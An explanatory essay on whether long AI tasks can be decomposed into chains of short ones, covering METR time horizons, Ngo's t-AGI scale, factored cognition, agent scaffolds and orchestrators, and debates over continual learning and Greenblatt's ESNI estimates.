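# Whether Long Tasks Reduce to Chains of Short Tasks: Decomposition, Agent Scaffolds and Long-Horizon AI Capability

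## What the question asks

Suppose an AI system reliably does programming tasks that take a skilled person about an hour, such as finding the cause of one failing test or writing a short script that converts data from one format to another. Its owner then gives it a project that would take one programmer three months, or about 500 working hours, such as building an online shop with a catalogue, a checkout and stock tracking. If the system takes on the whole project at once, it may well go wrong early on. But the project might also amount to 500 one-hour jobs, which the system does well. If a person or a piece of software could divide up the project, hand out the jobs and fit the results together, the same system might finish the shop with no improvement in the underlying AI.

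People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether long tasks can be done as chains of short ones. If they can, AI systems could take on months-long projects soon after they master tasks that take an hour or a day. Otherwise, each increase in task length will require better AI. The answer also affects how to interpret researchers' figures, because they have started to describe how capable a system is by the length of the tasks it can do.

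### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo argued that a yes-or-no threshold becomes less useful as systems get closer to it, and proposed a scale instead. A system counts as a t-AGI if it does better on most cognitive tasks than most human experts who are given time t for each task. Ngo's examples of t range from one second to one year.

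| Time the expert gets | Tasks on which the AI would have to do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answering trivia questions, recognising objects, spotting ungrammatical sentences |
| 1 minute | Answering questions about a short text or video, looking up a fact, justifying an opinion |
| 1 hour | Sitting exams, writing short articles, diagnosing patients, giving legal opinions |
| 1 day | Negotiating business deals, developing new apps, reviewing scientific papers |
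| 1 month | Founding a startup, writing a new operating system, making scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Basically everything |

The time limit t applies only to the human. Ngo sets aside how many copies of the AI run and for how long, reasoning that a system that can do a task at all will almost always need only a negligible share of the world's computing power to do it. So a t-AGI could be one copy working alone or a thousand copies working on parts of the same task.

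Ngo makes one year the last row, although some projects, such as the proof of Fermat's last theorem, take people much longer. He thinks such projects can almost always be "decomposed into subtasks that don't require full global context", though he grants that having the full context often helps people. He therefore assumes that work longer than a year reduces to tasks of a year or less. He does not assume the same for work longer than a month or a day, and he regards staying coherent over time as a very hard problem. One reader objected that gaining expertise, such as becoming a surgeon or learning higher mathematics from scratch, takes longer than a year. This is a good counterexample because one person must end up with all of the knowledge, which cannot be achieved by a succession of people who each study for a month.

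Ngo's scale is a definition, and nobody has tested a system against most cognitive tasks. The time horizon is a narrower measure that researchers can actually take. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on most of them. The tasks include a three-second question about which of four files is a shell script and an eight-hour job of speeding up a program that simulates trades. AI systems then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. For each system they fitted a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

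$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot\beta\big)$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each system. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons for other success rates, and Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

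Suppose the system in the opening example completes 80% of one-hour tasks. If its 50% horizon is five times longer, or five hours, extending its curve to a 500-hour project gives a success rate of about 2%. The curve is unreliable that far beyond the tasks METR timed, but the disagreement is roughly about this number. Someone who thinks the project will split cleanly can accept 2% if the system attempts it whole and still expect it to do far better once the work is divided.

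The time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an AI system can replace half the time, as one of the paper's main authors described it in a later set of clarifications for METR. People often mistake it for the length of time an AI can work unattended. The AI is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its current measurements. A system's success rate can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, and on tasks close to that length it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A system's failures can therefore come from particular tasks it cannot do, as well as from bad luck on tasks it can.

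METR also does not count a set of separate short tasks as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This excludes the cases in which splitting is trivially easy. METR's standard example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

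A one-hour time horizon is a much weaker achievement than one-hour AGI. Kwa and colleagues make the same distinction about their own forecast, which concerns month-long software tasks, not Ngo's 1-month AGI. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that people were still writing their own emails when the best system had a horizon of roughly an hour, even though most emails took less time than that to write.

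### The system and its parts

The AI in the opening example has at least two parts. One is the model, a trained neural network that takes in text and produces text. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, and three months of code, error messages and abandoned plans can easily exceed it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that a model working in a loop keeps generating material that might matter for the next step. Because this material may not all fit, something has to choose what goes into the window.

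A scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model its tools, keeps its notes, divides its work and restarts it. A talk at AI Engineer (2026), a conference for developers, described a scaffold for requests such as "build a copy of Slack", the workplace chat program. The scaffold first turns the request into a list of features, then creates a progress file, a code repository, a set-up script and flags that record which features pass their tests. A later session of the model can then continue the work from these files, with no memory of the earlier sessions.

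How much a scaffold adds depends on the job and the model. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering), a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests that scaffolding becomes quite important once a task fills at least a third or so of the context window. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says that scaffolds contain assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions go out of date. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that cleared the window, but a later model may not need them.

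"Agent" is a looser word. METR uses it for a model together with its scaffold. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* reports that some of the company's customers use it for fully autonomous systems and others for systems that follow a more prescribed path. METR's sense is the useful one here, because a model that fails at a long task on its own may succeed as part of a well-built agent.

Two further terms concern who directs the work. An orchestrator is the part of the scaffold, often a model itself, that assigns subtasks and combines the results. A human checkpoint is a point at which a person reviews, corrects or redirects the system. Checkpoints can be brief. The Redwood Research post recommends about 15 minutes of tips for each day the system runs. But if the person makes the hard decisions at these checkpoints, part of the ability to do long tasks belongs to that person, and a success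 proves less about the system. METR's time horizon doesn't measure the effect of checkpoints, because none of its tasks involves back-and-forth with a human. The METR author says there is no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job independently or would need the feedback a manager normally gives.

### Ways to cut up a long task

Decomposition means splitting a task into subtasks, doing them separately and combining the results. A task can be split in several ways, which fail differently.

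In a serial chain, each worker starts from the previous one's work. One session designs the shop's database, the next writes the code that reads from it, and another builds the pages that customers see. A mistake in the database design can spread to everything after it.

In a tree, an orchestrator divides the project into parts and may divide those parts again. Workers can then build the checkout and the stock system at the same time. The difficulty is combining the parts, because each can work by itself while the two follow different rules about, say, whether an unpaid order reserves an item.

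Repeated improvement against a test requires much less planning. Someone writes a large set of automatic tests for the finished shop, or has the AI write them. In each short session, the AI picks a failing test, changes the code until the test passes, and checks that nothing else has broken. Mistakes do less damage because the AI can repair them in a later session, provided that a test detects them.

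Developers already build small versions of all three. *Building effective agents*, Willison's blog post about Anthropic's guide of the same name, lists patterns in which one model call feeds the next, an orchestrator sends work to several calls and merges the results, or one model checks another's work. A three-month project would probably combine them.

### How strong the claim is

The reduction claim is that a system competent at short tasks can also do long ones, with tolerable overhead, once they are broken into short ones. People who argue about this claim often have different versions of it in mind.

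The weakest version of the claim is that some long tasks reduce to chains of short ones. One example is enough to establish this, if a system finished a large project in pieces and could not have done it as a single task.

A stronger version is that most long tasks reduce at a tolerable overhead. The overhead is the total labour used when a task is split, divided by what one continuous worker would need. If the shop takes one programmer 500 hours, but takes a relay of people working one hour each a total of 1,500 hours, the overhead is 3. AI labour is cheap, so a tolerable overhead may be much higher than any employer would accept from people. In the LessWrong discussion of *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, the post's author capped a related measure at about 100 times the normal labour. A reader of Redwood Research's blog held a version of this claim, with a "weak"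 guess that most tasks would split into eight-hour ones.

The strongest version of the claim is that all long tasks reduce to chains of short tasks, so beyond some task length there is nothing more to learn. Ngo's claim that they "almost always" do comes close, but it allows pieces up to a year long.

The length of the pieces matters as much as the words "some", "most" and "all". Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a 2026 post by a METR employee, observes that teams routinely divide month-long projects, but a typical one-hour task barely splits because the right next action depends on everything that came before. The post considers whether agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, and concludes that this probably won't fully work but might go surprisingly far in software. A reader could accept that conclusion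 about 80-hour pieces and still think that one-hour pieces would not work.

Settling the claim about most tasks requires evidence from a fair range of long tasks, including some that were not chosen for looking easy to divide, rather than a single success or failure.

### What has to be true for it to work

The shop can be built in short pieces only if the work can be suitably divided. Some work is hard to divide this way. The Planned Obsolescence post gives the example of a simple browser game, where the programmer writing the rules discovers that they depend on how the graphics work.

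Someone also has to work out how to divide the project, and that may itself be a long task. The same post gives two months as a guess for how long it might take to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who can't see the whole project. If so, a system limited to one-hour tasks could do all the pieces but still be unable to produce the plan.

Someone also has to be able to check the pieces, because an orchestrator that cannot tell a working checkout from a broken one will build on both. And workers have to pass on what they know, including what people seldom write down, such as why an earlier worker rejected the obvious design.

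How the task is split affects which of these is hardest to meet. A tree needs a good plan near the start, and a chain depends heavily on its handovers. Repeated improvement can work with little planning or handover, because the failing tests show what to do next and the code holds most of what the next worker needs, but it relies almost entirely on the tests. If the tests don't cover something that customers care about, the system can pass every one and still deliver a bad shop.

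## The case that long tasks reduce to short ones

Researchers asked this question about human thinking before any AI system could do an hour of programming. They wanted to know whether many people could solve a hard problem together if each spent only a few minutes on a small part of it.

### Factored cognition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Ought, a non-profit research group, worked on this hypothesis under the name factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can give up to 100 tasks to copies of herself, who also get 15 minutes each but run so fast that their answers come back at once. Each copy can also consult 100 copies of its own. With two layers of copies, 10,101 workers put in a total of about 2,500 hours, more than one person's working year. A third layer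 raises the total to about 125 working years, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes. Ought asks which tasks, if any, would remain out of reach.

People train an AI partly by judging its work, which fails once the work is too complicated for them to judge. To address this AI safety problem, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* to build up the training signal for hard problems by combining solutions to easier ones. The AI learns to imitate what a person and several AI assistants produce together, and the improved AI then serves as the assistants in the next round. This works only if hard problems can be split into easier ones.

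A 2018 talk by Ought describes the scheme in enough detail to follow how it would handle a question such as whether the 1918 influenza pandemic helped cause the Great Depression.

1. The first worker opens a workspace that holds the question and a budget, which limits how much work other people can do on it. She starts by asking "What approach should we take to this question?", and a second worker spends 15 minutes on that. He suggests checking the dates, listing the ways an epidemic could depress an economy ten years later, and estimating the size of each effect.
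2. She sends these out as sub-questions and divides the budget among them. Each goes to a different person, who sees the sub-question and nothing else. Whoever gets "When did the pandemic end?" looks it up and replies.
3. Another worker gets "How much did the deaths reduce spending in the 1920s?" He can't answer this in 15 minutes, so he splits it again, into how many people died, how old they were and how much such people usually spent. If the evidence is in a long book, he passes on a pointer, a reference that other workers can open, and asks about one part of the book at a time.
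4. The answers travel back up. Each worker combines the ones she asked for, until the first workspace contains enough to answer the original question.

Nobody carries any memory from one workspace to the next. Whatever the group knows, somebody has written down.

It is a mathematical fact that this scheme can carry out any algorithm. For example, workers can multiply two large numbers by splitting the job into smaller multiplications and adding up the results. But Ought acknowledges that workers who could run the right program might still be unable to come up with it in short shifts. The argument assumes they can, which is an empirical claim. Ought proposes spending some of the budget on choosing the approach and, if necessary, on choosing how to choose it. That may help a great deal, but the people making those choices also have only 15 minutes each.

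The pieces also have to get simpler at each split, or the tree never ends. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano sketched a condition for this. He imagined drawing questions at random with probabilities μ, and defined the complexity of a question Q as −log μ(Q), so that rarer questions count as more complex. Half of the draws work by picking a random question and then picking one of the N sub-questions that arise in answering it. If a sub-question Q′ can arise from many different questions Qᵢ, its probability is therefore fairly high:

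$$\mu(Q') > \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \mu(Q_i)$$

Q′ is simpler than the original question as long as the original has less than 1/(2N) of the total probability of all the Qᵢ. With 16 sub-questions, someone who sees one of them must have less than a 1-in-32 chance of guessing the original. "When did the pandemic end?" passes easily because many questions lead to it, but a sub-question that spells out most of the original argument would fail. Christiano was sure this was not the right definition and expected to find a better one. Still, in his sketch, sub-questions are simpler only because they leave out information about the original question, so the workers' lack of context is part of how the method works.

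Christiano accepted that some abilities can't be split. A fluent speaker can translate a French sentence without knowing how she does it, so she can't divide the job into steps for other people. He proposed to split such tasks anyway and accept worse translations. He needed a weaker premise, which he called universality, that enough of these limited workers, suitably organised, could form a group as intelligent as one likes. He left open whether they could do this or would get stuck. The 2018 talk gives a harder case, a problem from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who has reached that page has built up concepts by solving dozens of easier problems. Workers with 15 minutes each would have to replace those concepts with written structures, and the speaker said it wasn't entirely clear to him how they would do it.

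Factored cognition also allows far more total work than the reduction claim can. Ought accepted decompositions in which the work grows exponentially, because it planned to train a model that was cheap to run to imitate the tree's answers and never to run the whole tree. So the hypothesis could be true and still be useless to the owner of the online shop, who has to pay for every piece. Ought later tried parts of the scheme with people, including a relay of programmers working on puzzles.

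### The orchestrator argument

The version that people now apply to AI agents allows much longer pieces. Its most direct statement is a comment by the reader of Redwood Research's blog who guessed that most tasks would split into eight-hour ones. Once a system reaches some time horizon T, the reader wrote, "an orchestrator should be able to chunk out an arbitrary-length project" into T-hour pieces. The system could then do far more than T hours of work, so its measured horizon on well-specified tasks should "just go vertical". The reader made an exception for tasks that use a lot of computing power.

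If no such T exists, some projects must remain a week-long "ball of complexity" however anyone divides them. The reader also asked what that would look like, and couldn't picture how a human would "unblock" such a project. The reader seems to be thinking that a manager usually gets a stuck employee moving with something short, such as a missing fact or a suggestion about what to do first. That is a reason to doubt that indivisible week-long tasks are common, though it is hardly evidence.

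The comment doesn't explain why T should exist. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, suggests that human work seems to get easier to divide as it gets longer because few tasks are long in themselves. Writing one command feels like a one-second task and fixing a simple bug feels like a one-hour task, but hardly anything feels like a one-year task in the same way. She thinks most software projects that take many person-months might be made up of tasks that each take a few weeks. She makes an exception for a mathematician who struggles with a conjecture for a year before the breakthrough.

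In Cotra's version, the orchestrator doesn't need to be more capable than the workers. One agent that can do 80-hour tasks acts as manager and spends its working week deciding how to divide the project. The others build the parts, and all of them keep records good enough that none has to hold the whole project in mind. She has doubts, partly because people on a project benefit from a sense of the bigger picture that their task lists don't capture. But agents are cheaper and more patient than people, so they could do far more documentation and tracking than any human team would tolerate.

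The argument makes four empirical assumptions about T-hour pieces, which apply to any divided project: the work can be split into such pieces, an agent limited to T hours can find the split, something catches failures, and the records contain what the next agent needs. Software teams routinely split work into pieces of a few weeks, but this is little evidence that it can be split into eight-hour pieces. Catching failures matters a great deal because an agent with a 50% time horizon of T fails about half the time on T-hour tasks. If a 500-hour project splits into ten 50-hour pieces and each succeeds half the time, all ten succeed at the first attempt about once in a thousand tries.

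Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Cotra's at METR, proposed a measure that fits this argument. He would count the calendar time a large team needs for a task, rather than the time one person needs working alone, because team time may be closer to the task's real difficulty. In one of his examples, counting how many times *Anna Karenina* mentions a horse might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could do it in about a minute. Cotra thinks team time and solo time have been very similar on METR's tasks, which run up to about 20 hours, because METR chose tasks that are hard to split. She expects the two to diverge on longer tasks.

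This could make the ordinary time horizon, which is measured in solo time, rise sharply even if progress measured in team time is steady. Suppose a large team needs 60 hours for a project that would take one person 500 hours, and 120 hours for one that would take one person 5,000. If an AI system can handle the first project and later the second, its horizon has doubled in team time but risen tenfold in solo time.

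A steep rise in measured horizons wouldn't establish that long tasks can be split into short ones, however, because it could have another cause. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that each doubling of the horizon will become easier beyond some point, because an AI that keeps noticing and repairing its own mistakes can go on indefinitely. Such an AI might finish the shop in one continuous effort, without an orchestrator. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same model the same project both whole and split into short tasks.

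### Splitting instead of better models

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest recent claim for decomposition. It describes splitting tasks as "orthogonal" to building more intelligent models, meaning that it is an independent way to make AI more capable. The system breaks a task into the smallest possible steps, gives each step to a fresh call of a large language model (LLM), and chooses each answer by a vote among repeated attempts. Using a small, cheap model, it made more than a million moves without an error in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs.

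Part of their reasoning applies well beyond puzzles. When a model does a long task in one go, everything it has produced stays in its context window, and its answers get less reliable as that material builds up. A fresh call includes only what the current step requires, which in the puzzle is just the positions of the discs, the previous move and the general strategy.

Meyerson and colleagues defined the steps in advance and wrote the strategy into every prompt, because they wanted to test whether models can carry out a plan, separately from whether they can think of one. They call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question. They also assumed that at each step the model is likely to produce the right answer and that no wrong answer is more likely, and they checked this by measuring error rates on a sample of moves.

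Given those premises, the claim that splitting can substitute for a better model is well supported. The shop is different because nobody supplies the list of steps, and a weak model may usually fail at many of the steps a planner would write down, such as designing the database. A better model gets more kinds of steps right and can manage larger ones. So for most real projects the two ways of scaling are probably connected, because the model's ability determines which divisions are usable.

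### What organisations show

Meyerson and colleagues open their paper with skyscrapers, hospitals and the iPhone. They cite an estimate that about a billion people contribute to the iPhone's supply chain. Many people find such examples the most persuasive argument for the reduction claim. No employee could build an iPhone alone, yet firms build millions of them, so it seems that well-organised ordinary workers doing limited jobs can achieve almost anything.

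Organisations can do what no member could do alone, but the argument also needs each member's part to be short, and that premise is mostly false. An engineer's part of a phone is small compared with the phone, but she may work on it for months or years. She remembers what she tried, and every hour of her work benefits from that context. Context also affects METR's measurements. The people it times know much less about the task than professionals doing equivalent work in their own jobs, so its estimates of how long an expert takes are probably too high.

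An AI limited to one-hour tasks should be compared to a firm that replaces its entire staff every hour with equally skilled strangers, who have only the files to work from. The success of ordinary firms is not evidence that such a firm could build a phone.

Employees can also talk to one another, including about things no manager foresaw. Suppose the programmer building the shop's checkout mentions at lunch that she will reserve stock as soon as a customer fills a basket. A colleague who tried that last month can warn her that abandoned baskets tied up half the inventory. In Ought's basic scheme, the colleague would never have heard of her plan, because workers see only the questions sent to them.

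Organisations are therefore good evidence that very large projects divide into parts that each take a person months. This is close to Ngo's assumption about projects longer than a year, but these parts are much longer than the eight-hour pieces in the orchestrator argument. Even then, dividing the work loses some efficiency. *Resources, Effort, and Duration*, a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), notes that doubling the people on an activity doesn't necessarily halve the time it takes.

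Someone who accepts the reduction claim can reply that AI workers needn't share the weaknesses of strangers who each work for an hour. Engineers can let agents message each other, and Ought itself considered a variant in which workers ask clarifying questions. The loss of context may also matter less, because an agent that absorbs three months of records in a few minutes is in a much better position than a new employee on her first morning. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that AIs may soon be better than people at leaving notes for one another, and that they are already extremely good, compared with people, at taking in the complicated state of a project, provided someone has written it down reasonably clearly. In most firms, though, a good deal of that state is only in people's heads.

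## The case that they do not

Workers work out some of what they know on the job, so it couldn't have been in any file when they started. People who doubt the reduction claim think that much long work depends on such knowledge. If a programmer spends the first month of a project coming to understand an unusual problem, dividing that month among 160 strangers, for an hour each, may leave each of them with little more than a first impression.

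### Why length might matter in itself

Ngo's scale is based on the assumption that the length of a task is a good guide to how hard an AI will find it, and *Clarifying and predicting AGI* gives his reasons. Even people find it hard to stay coherent over time, although he assumes that evolution selected strongly for it. For language models, longer episodes also move further from anything in their training. Developers can't easily fix this by training on longer tasks, because each attempt takes more computing power and more real time, so they collect fewer examples. Ngo also suspects that current neural network designs are bad at long tasks, but he gives this little weight because he expects engineers to find fixes.

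One reader questioned the argument from evolution. The reader wrote that evolution may have selected for lasting attachments and long-term memory, but that people have had abstract thinking for only about 50,000 years. They may struggle with long abstract projects simply because evolution has had little time to improve that ability. If so, human difficulty with these projects is weak evidence about machines that engineers train to do them.

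Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed with Ngo about training. He thought developers could train mostly on short tasks and then fine-tune a little on long ones. Once systems were very good at all tasks of about 2,000 seconds (roughly half an hour), he expected them to generalise quickly to much longer ones. If he is right, task length matters less than Ngo thinks. But this would not support the claim that long tasks reduce to chains of short ones, since such a system could do long tasks without breaking them up.

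Ngo also distinguished between writing a plan and carrying it out. In 2023 he thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing multi-step plans in a wide range of fields, while the best humans would still be better at pursuing a plan over several days. His reason was that written plans are of limited use, and that the best are often "try X, see what happens, iterate". An orchestrator can't break a plan like that into a list of jobs in advance.

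Another reader thought that May 2024 tests by the UK's AI Safety Institute supported Ngo. Two models completed 20–40% of tasks that take a person less than an hour, and none that take more than four hours. On short tasks they often made small slips, such as syntax errors. On long ones they made good initial plans but tested their work too little or failed to correct early mistakes. Current models are far stronger, so the percentages are only of historical interest. The types of failure are also weaker evidence for Ngo than they seem, because a scaffold that tests each piece could prevent many of them.

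### A month with an unfamiliar device

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ngo's post with an example from his own career. He had worked on the early design of a new type of lidar, a device that measures distances with laser light, and nothing much like it existed on the internet. Over a month or two of puzzling over how it worked and how to estimate its performance, he built up a large set of concepts specific to the device. If someone then suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately start listing the good and bad effects and ways to deal with the bad ones, even if the question had never come up.

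He began answering within a second, but Byrnes was interested in the ability he had used in the month or two before. A manager who tried to divide that time into one-hour jobs couldn't have written the most useful questions at the start, because they depended on concepts that nobody had yet. A stranger who took over in the third week could have read the calculations, but would have had to rebuild the concepts behind them before adding anything, which would probably take more than an hour. Ought's example of a student halfway through a mathematics textbook raises a similar difficulty, though in that case the concepts have already been written down.

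Ngo replied that the answer depends on what the task is. If the task is a month of new research on lidar, his framework already predicts that it needs a 1-month AGI. If the task is to answer questions about the exact device that one expert has been studying, he considered the comparison unfair to the AI. This is a reasonable defence of his definition, and it also means that anyone who splits the project must count the month of learning as part of the work, even if the answers come quickly afterwards.

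They still disagreed about how similar month-long tasks are to one another. Byrnes pointed out that summarising a 10,000-page book would also take a person a month, but he thought models could already do it or soon would, partly because a hundred workers could each summarise a hundred pages in parallel and another could merge the results. He thought a month of new lidar research, however, was "forever beyond LLMs" and would require new algorithms.

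Ngo agreed that AI won't master all one-month tasks at once, but he expected the gaps between them to be smaller than people would think. He also thought Byrnes had made summarizing the book sound too easy. He expected AI to write passable summaries soon, because a summary improves gradually with the writer's skill. But he thought AI would take significantly longer to beat the summary a typical expert could write in a month, because the expert would have explored how the book's ideas connect. If the book were divided among workers, one might leave out a remark on page 40 that explains a death on page 9,000.

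If Ngo is right about the book, the case against reduction extends well beyond original research. Splitting would be enough to do many long tasks passably, but far fewer expertly. The lidar example, though, is one person's recollection of how he did one job. It is good evidence that people do some long tasks by learning, but much weaker evidence that those tasks can't be done any other way.

### What splitting would cure

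AI systems also fail at long tasks that require much less discovery. These failures have at least five plausible explanations, and researchers have not yet established how much each contributes. Decomposition would help a great deal if some of them are right and very little if others are.

Long tasks may require more judgment and taste. A one-minute programming task might be a ten-line function, which is easy to specify and mark. An eight-hour task usually involves design choices that are harder to score, and a month-long one may involve finding out what a client wants or writing code that other people can maintain. METR (2026) also notes that most months-long human tasks require collaboration, whereas its own tasks are all self-contained. Decomposition does little to solve this problem, because someone still has to make the design choices. It can also make the problem worse by forcing that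 person to make them before anyone has written any code. Twenty workers can also each write a tidy part of the online shop in a different style, which makes the code as a whole hard to maintain.

A second possibility is that long tasks require narrower expertise. Many of METR's longer tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that require practical knowledge a person can't easily look up. This pattern may be a side effect of METR's rule that a long task can't be a bundle of short ones. Missing expertise probably doesn't explain much of the failure on METR's tasks, since models seem to have good knowledge of those fields, but it could matter a lot in other work. Splitting the task doesn't supply the missing knowledge. At best it isolates the part that needs a specialist, so that the orchestrator can send that part to a different system or a person.

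The case for decomposition is strongest if models fail at long tasks because of random errors. Longer tasks have more steps, and so more chances for an error. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the task. It then completes 100 steps about 37% of the time. Dividing the work into ten pieces of ten steps doesn't help by itself, because the model must still get all 100 steps right. But if someone can reliably check each piece and allow one retry, the chance of finishing rises to about 91%. The improvement comes from checking, and splitting helps by making the checks more frequent. A constant failure rate is too simple, however, because when the rate is fitted to AI agents' results, it falls as a task goes on.

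Drift is a related explanation that includes Ngo's point about training. A 16-hour task can fill tens of millions of tokens, the small units in which models process text, and most of them are the model's own output. The model may become less competent because it has seen little like this before. It may also treat its earlier mistakes as a sign of what kind of agent it is and make more. A fresh session directly addresses both problems because it starts with a short, familiar kind of job. This works less well if the notes carried over from the previous session contain the mistakes.

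Finally, models may be bad at managing time and resources. A model can write a simple function in one go, but to get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, it has to decide how to use limited time and computing power. Models often misjudge how long their work takes, and they may persist with a failing approach. A scaffold can limit the damage by giving each piece of work a budget and stopping the worker when it runs out. But then the orchestrator has to decide how much to give each piece before it knows which will be difficult. If the orchestrator is the same model, it has the same weakness, and its mistakes do more harm than a worker's.

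### Whether notes can replace learning

None of these explanations quite covers the lidar project, where the necessary expertise didn't exist until Byrnes developed it. A supporter of the reduction claim can answer that each worker should write down what it has learned for the next. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel doubts that this would be enough. TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) recounts his analogy, in which a new child makes each attempt to play a saxophone piece, with only written notes on what went wrong last time. No child would become a musician this way. But the analogy exaggerates the problem for office work, because written notes convey less of a physical skill than of a design.

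Patel complains that models lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving from experience after training. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see this lack as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI. A model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* says that models are good at picking up a writing style or a notation from a few examples in the context window, but that nothing carries this learning into the weights.

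Perhaps a large enough context window would work instead. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long-context inference* estimates that a million tokens can hold only about half an hour of computer work recorded as screenshots. Ten million would hold about six hours, so the 500-hour online shop would need more than 800 million. But if text and audio were enough, about 40 million tokens might hold several months of experience.

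Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that more room in the context window wouldn't solve the problem. He imagines a model trained on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, along with everything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asked hard questions that go beyond them, and Byrnes predicts that it would fail. Each time a model produces a token, it processes its context through a fixed number of layers, one after another. Understanding eigenvectors requires first understanding matrix multiplication, and he thinks there are too few layers to build up the whole subject from nothing. In his view, writing notes doesn't help, because the model has to read them with the same unchanged weights.

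A commenter replied that good notes could shorten the process. Once the model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation that its early layers can process quickly, leaving the later layers to build on it. Training that rewards success on long tasks could teach it to write explanations it can use and to try another when one fails. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this and that such training would be inefficient. He added that AI research may not require anything as deep as inventing linear algebra, because the concepts are already well developed. The same is true of running an online shop, so that work could still be divided into short tasks even if Byrnes is right about the lidar.

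Another commenter objected that people could have used Byrnes's argument ten years earlier to rule out eight-hour tasks, which involve some learning about an unfamiliar code base. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test with ordinary tasks, because whenever a model succeeds, he can say that the task required no new concepts. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises a similar possibility, that examples in the context window only help a model recall what it learned in training. Its evidence was that models struggled with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to require new ideas. That evidence is weaker now that models have scored highly on the original version of the puzzles. But we can't tell from a high score whether a model formed new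 concepts or had seen similar ones in training.

A fair test therefore needs a subject that is absent from the model's training data. Removing linear algebra from modern training data would be a huge job, but *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model trained only on text from before 1931. Linear algebra is older than that, so the test would have to use a later subject, such as lasers or lidar. Researchers could give one copy of the model textbooks on lasers and let it work through them over many sessions, carrying over only its own notes. They could train a second copy's weights on the same books, then ask both to solve design problems that the books don't cover. If the second copy did well and the first did not, the result would strongly support Byrnes. If the first copy's answers kept improving as its notes grew, the case for notes would be much stronger.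 Talkie is small by current standards, so both copies might fail, and researchers would then have to repeat the experiment with a larger model.

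## The view that it depends on how well the task can be delegated

On a third view, how well a task can be delegated matters more than how long it takes, and success at one long task may tell us little about another. For example, a programmer might take two months to rewrite an existing program so that the copy passes the original's tests, about as long as Steven Byrnes spent learning how his lidar worked. A manager could give the rewriting to a succession of strangers, because each could run the tests to see what still needed doing, but she couldn't delegate learning how the lidar worked in the same way.

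This view emerged from an exchange in April 2026, when Ryan Greenblatt published *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on Redwood Research's blog and on LessWrong. A LessWrong commenter offered a different explanation of his evidence.

### A twentyfold gap

Greenblatt noticed that AI systems did much better on some large software tasks than METR's measurements suggest. He called these ESNI tasks. "ES" stands for software work on which an AI can check its progress easily and cheaply. "NI" means that the work needs few ideas that aren't already on the internet. Writing a drop-in replacement for an existing program is a typical example. Developing a new machine-learning method that takes a month of computing to test would fail both conditions.

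Greenblatt estimated that the 50% time horizon was about 20 times longer on ESNI tasks than on METR's suite, and thought a factor well over 100 was plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about 4. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a leading public model at the time, was about 12 hours. Twenty times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. His direct estimate for public models at the start of March 2026 was between a month and several years, on a budget roughly equal to what a person would cost.

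These numbers are imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Greenblatt judged the ESNI horizon from a few demonstrations, including software projects he had run himself, rather than by fitting a curve to timed tasks.

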